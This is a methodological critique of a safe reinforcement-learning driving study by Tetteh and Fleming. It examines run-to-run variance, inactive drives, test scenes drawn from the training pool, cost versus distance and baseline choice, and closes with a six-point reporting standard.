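An accident gave Tetteh and Fleming a second look at their own method. They had trained another set of MetaDrive policies to test a different confidence setting, then found that the setting had never taken effect. The result was five more runs per level with an identical configuration:

| Setting | First set | Second set | Both sets together | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
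| Easiest | 32.7% | 25.2% | 28.0% | 14.0% |
| Middle | 28.0% | 21.2% | 24.6% | 26.0% |
| Hardest | 19.4% | 27.6% | 22.1% | 31.6% |

The two sets differ by 7 to 8 points at every level, although the method did not change. On the four seeds that both sets used in the hardest setting, the difference was 11.5 points, almost as large as the 12.2-point improvement over the baseline. Combining the sets reduces that improvement to about 9.5 points. With only the second set, the paper would have reported a fall of 4 points.

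Other evidence supports the direction of the effect more than its size. Tetteh and Fleming also trained policies with two alternative sets of sentences. These policies had catastrophe rates well below the baseline in the hardest setting (22.2% and 20.4%) but well above it in the easiest (26.0% and 23.3%). All of these comparisons reuse the same baseline runs, so part of the improvement could still be due to those runs being unusually bad.

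### Did the cars drive less?

In the hardest setting, 143 of 500 drives with CLIP (28.6%) had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 26 of 500 (5.2%) for the baseline. A low return with no cost suggests that the car did very little.

Tetteh and Fleming note that these drives were concentrated in two training runs. But two runs contain only 100 drives, so at least 43 of the 143 must have come from the other eight runs. That is at least 11% of the drives in those eight runs, still about twice the baseline's share.

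Excluding the inactive drives halves the gap in catastrophe rates, from 12 percentage points to 6. With CLIP, 97 of the remaining 357 drives were catastrophes (27%), compared with 158 of 474 for the baseline (33%). This isn't a fair correction, since the agent may have been sensibly cautious in some of the excluded drives, but it shows that inactivity could explain a large part of the result.

The average return doesn't settle the question, because return and cost had a correlation of −0.995 across the 36 MetaDrive runs, which makes return almost a second measurement of cost. Return improved from −653 to −468 in the hardest setting, but this doesn't establish that the driving got better, since a parked car would presumably score about 0 and beat both methods. Distance and arrivals would have been far more useful measures, but the evaluation measured progress only on the racing track.

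### When test scenes come from the training set

In June, Tetteh and Fleming had reported that the catastrophe rate in MetaDrive's middle setting fell from 41% to 26%, with an interval for the change of −26 to −5 percentage points, in scenes they described as held out from training. They found almost no change in the hardest setting. Three months later, there was an improvement in the hardest setting but no longer in the middle one.

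The test scenes, which were meant to be new, came from the training pool. MetaDrive divides the requested scene number by the size of its pool and uses the remainder as the scene number. The June paper warned that the default pool of 100 silently turns new scene numbers into old ones, and recommended a pool of 10,000. But the tests started at scene 10,000, which leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 10,000, so they reused scenes 0 to 19.

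It is unclear how much this helped the policies, because nobody recorded which scenes came up in training. Each run lasted a million steps, with up to 1,000 steps per episode. If most episodes ran to the limit and the simulator picked scenes evenly, a policy would have trained on only about a tenth of the pool. The overlap may therefore be small, but the results still aren't evidence of how the policies would perform on unfamiliar roads.

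Other changes probably mattered more. The earlier tests used 20 drives per run, random traffic, and a simulator that carried information from one drive to the next. In September, Tetteh and Fleming used 50 drives, fixed the traffic, and started a fresh simulator each time. They had also trained new policies, so no single change explains the reversal.

### Cost and distance on the racing track

The racing track, where no car finished a single stage, shows how misleading cost can be. Six methods drove a total of 950 test episodes there with trained policies. *Path length* is how far the car moved, and *net progress* is how much closer it got to its next goal:

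| Method | Cost | Path length | Net progress | Cost per unit of path | Cost per unit of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no cost limit | 342.0 | 5.69 | 2.29 | 60 | 149 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, unmatched | 85.8 | 3.47 | 1.05 | 25 | 82 |
| CPO | 38.9 | 2.23 | 0.53 | 17 | 73 |
| CLIP bonus | 21.6 | 1.91 | 0.57 | 11 | 38 |
| CLIP bonus and multiplier term | 22.6 | 2.14 | 0.55 | 11 | 41 |
| Full CLIP method with confidence weighting | 15.7 | 2.31 | 0.40 | 7 | 40 |

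Across the six methods, the correlation between cost and path length was 0.98. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that lower cost largely reflected less movement. That is true of the two methods at the top of the table, which moved furthest and hit the most barriers. It explains much less about the other four, whose costs differed by a factor of 2.5 despite similar path lengths. Across individual drives, the correlation was only 0.38.

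Dividing collisions by path length makes the full CLIP method look clearly best. Dividing them by net progress removes its lead over the simpler CLIP versions, because it travelled slightly further than they did but didn't get as close to the goal. None of the cars raced safely by either measure, but net progress is the better denominator on a track with a destination, because a car can lengthen its path by weaving or circling.

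The choice of baseline also reversed the result. On the first 20 test drives per run, the full CLIP method had a catastrophe rate of 8.0%. The unmatched PPO-Lagrangian baseline in the table, which used different training settings, had a rate of 18.3%. Another PPO-Lagrangian baseline, with matching settings, had a rate of 2.5%, but it had only two training runs, so that rate reflects a single catastrophe in 40 drives. Its path length was not measured. Tetteh and Fleming therefore treat the comparison as uninformative about safety, which seems right.

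Even the matched baseline's ranking against the CLIP method depends on which training rounds are measured. In the last round, the baseline's average cost was 20.9, slightly better than the CLIP method's 22.4. Over the last ten rounds, it averaged 41.4, nearly twice the CLIP method's 22.5. A researcher who chose the time window after seeing these numbers could have reported either method as better.

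### A reporting standard

A paper that claims fewer collisions should give readers enough information to check for each of these problems:

1. **Training runs.** Report every run separately, including failures, and decide in advance which checkpoint to test. In MetaDrive's hardest setting, catastrophe rates varied between runs by about 11 points. With that much variation, a researcher would need about 20 runs per method for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points.
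2. **Intervals.** Resample training runs, since drives by the same policy are not independent evidence about the method. Where there are no collisions, give an upper limit instead of calling the rate zero. A hundred clean drives by one policy are compatible with a collision rate of up to about 3%.
3. **Matched baselines.** Give the baseline the same seeds, update settings, tuning effort and number of runs. In June, Tetteh and Fleming retrained their method with a higher starting multiplier after disappointing results in the hardest setting, but compared it with the old baseline. The baseline might have improved too.
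4. **Progress beside cost.** Put collisions, distance, time and arrivals in the same table, as totals. Count standstills and lane departures separately, and include a parked car as a reference. If it wins on the main safety measure, that measure needs a companion.
5. **Held-out scenes.** Save the actual scene numbers used in training and testing and check that they don't overlap. Fix the traffic so that every method meets the same situations.
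6. **Exclusions.** List the runs left out and why. One CLIP run on the racing track had saved only its untrained policy. Including it would have raised that method's catastrophe rate from 6.0% to 20.7%, so a reader needs to know that someone removed it for a good reason.

The headline should name one baseline and use it for every number. For the hardest MetaDrive setting, an accurate headline would be that, in ten runs per method on scenes from the training pool, catastrophes fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, while apparently inactive drives rose from 5.2% to 28.6%. It should also give the interval for the reduction in catastrophes, which was 3 to 22 percentage points.
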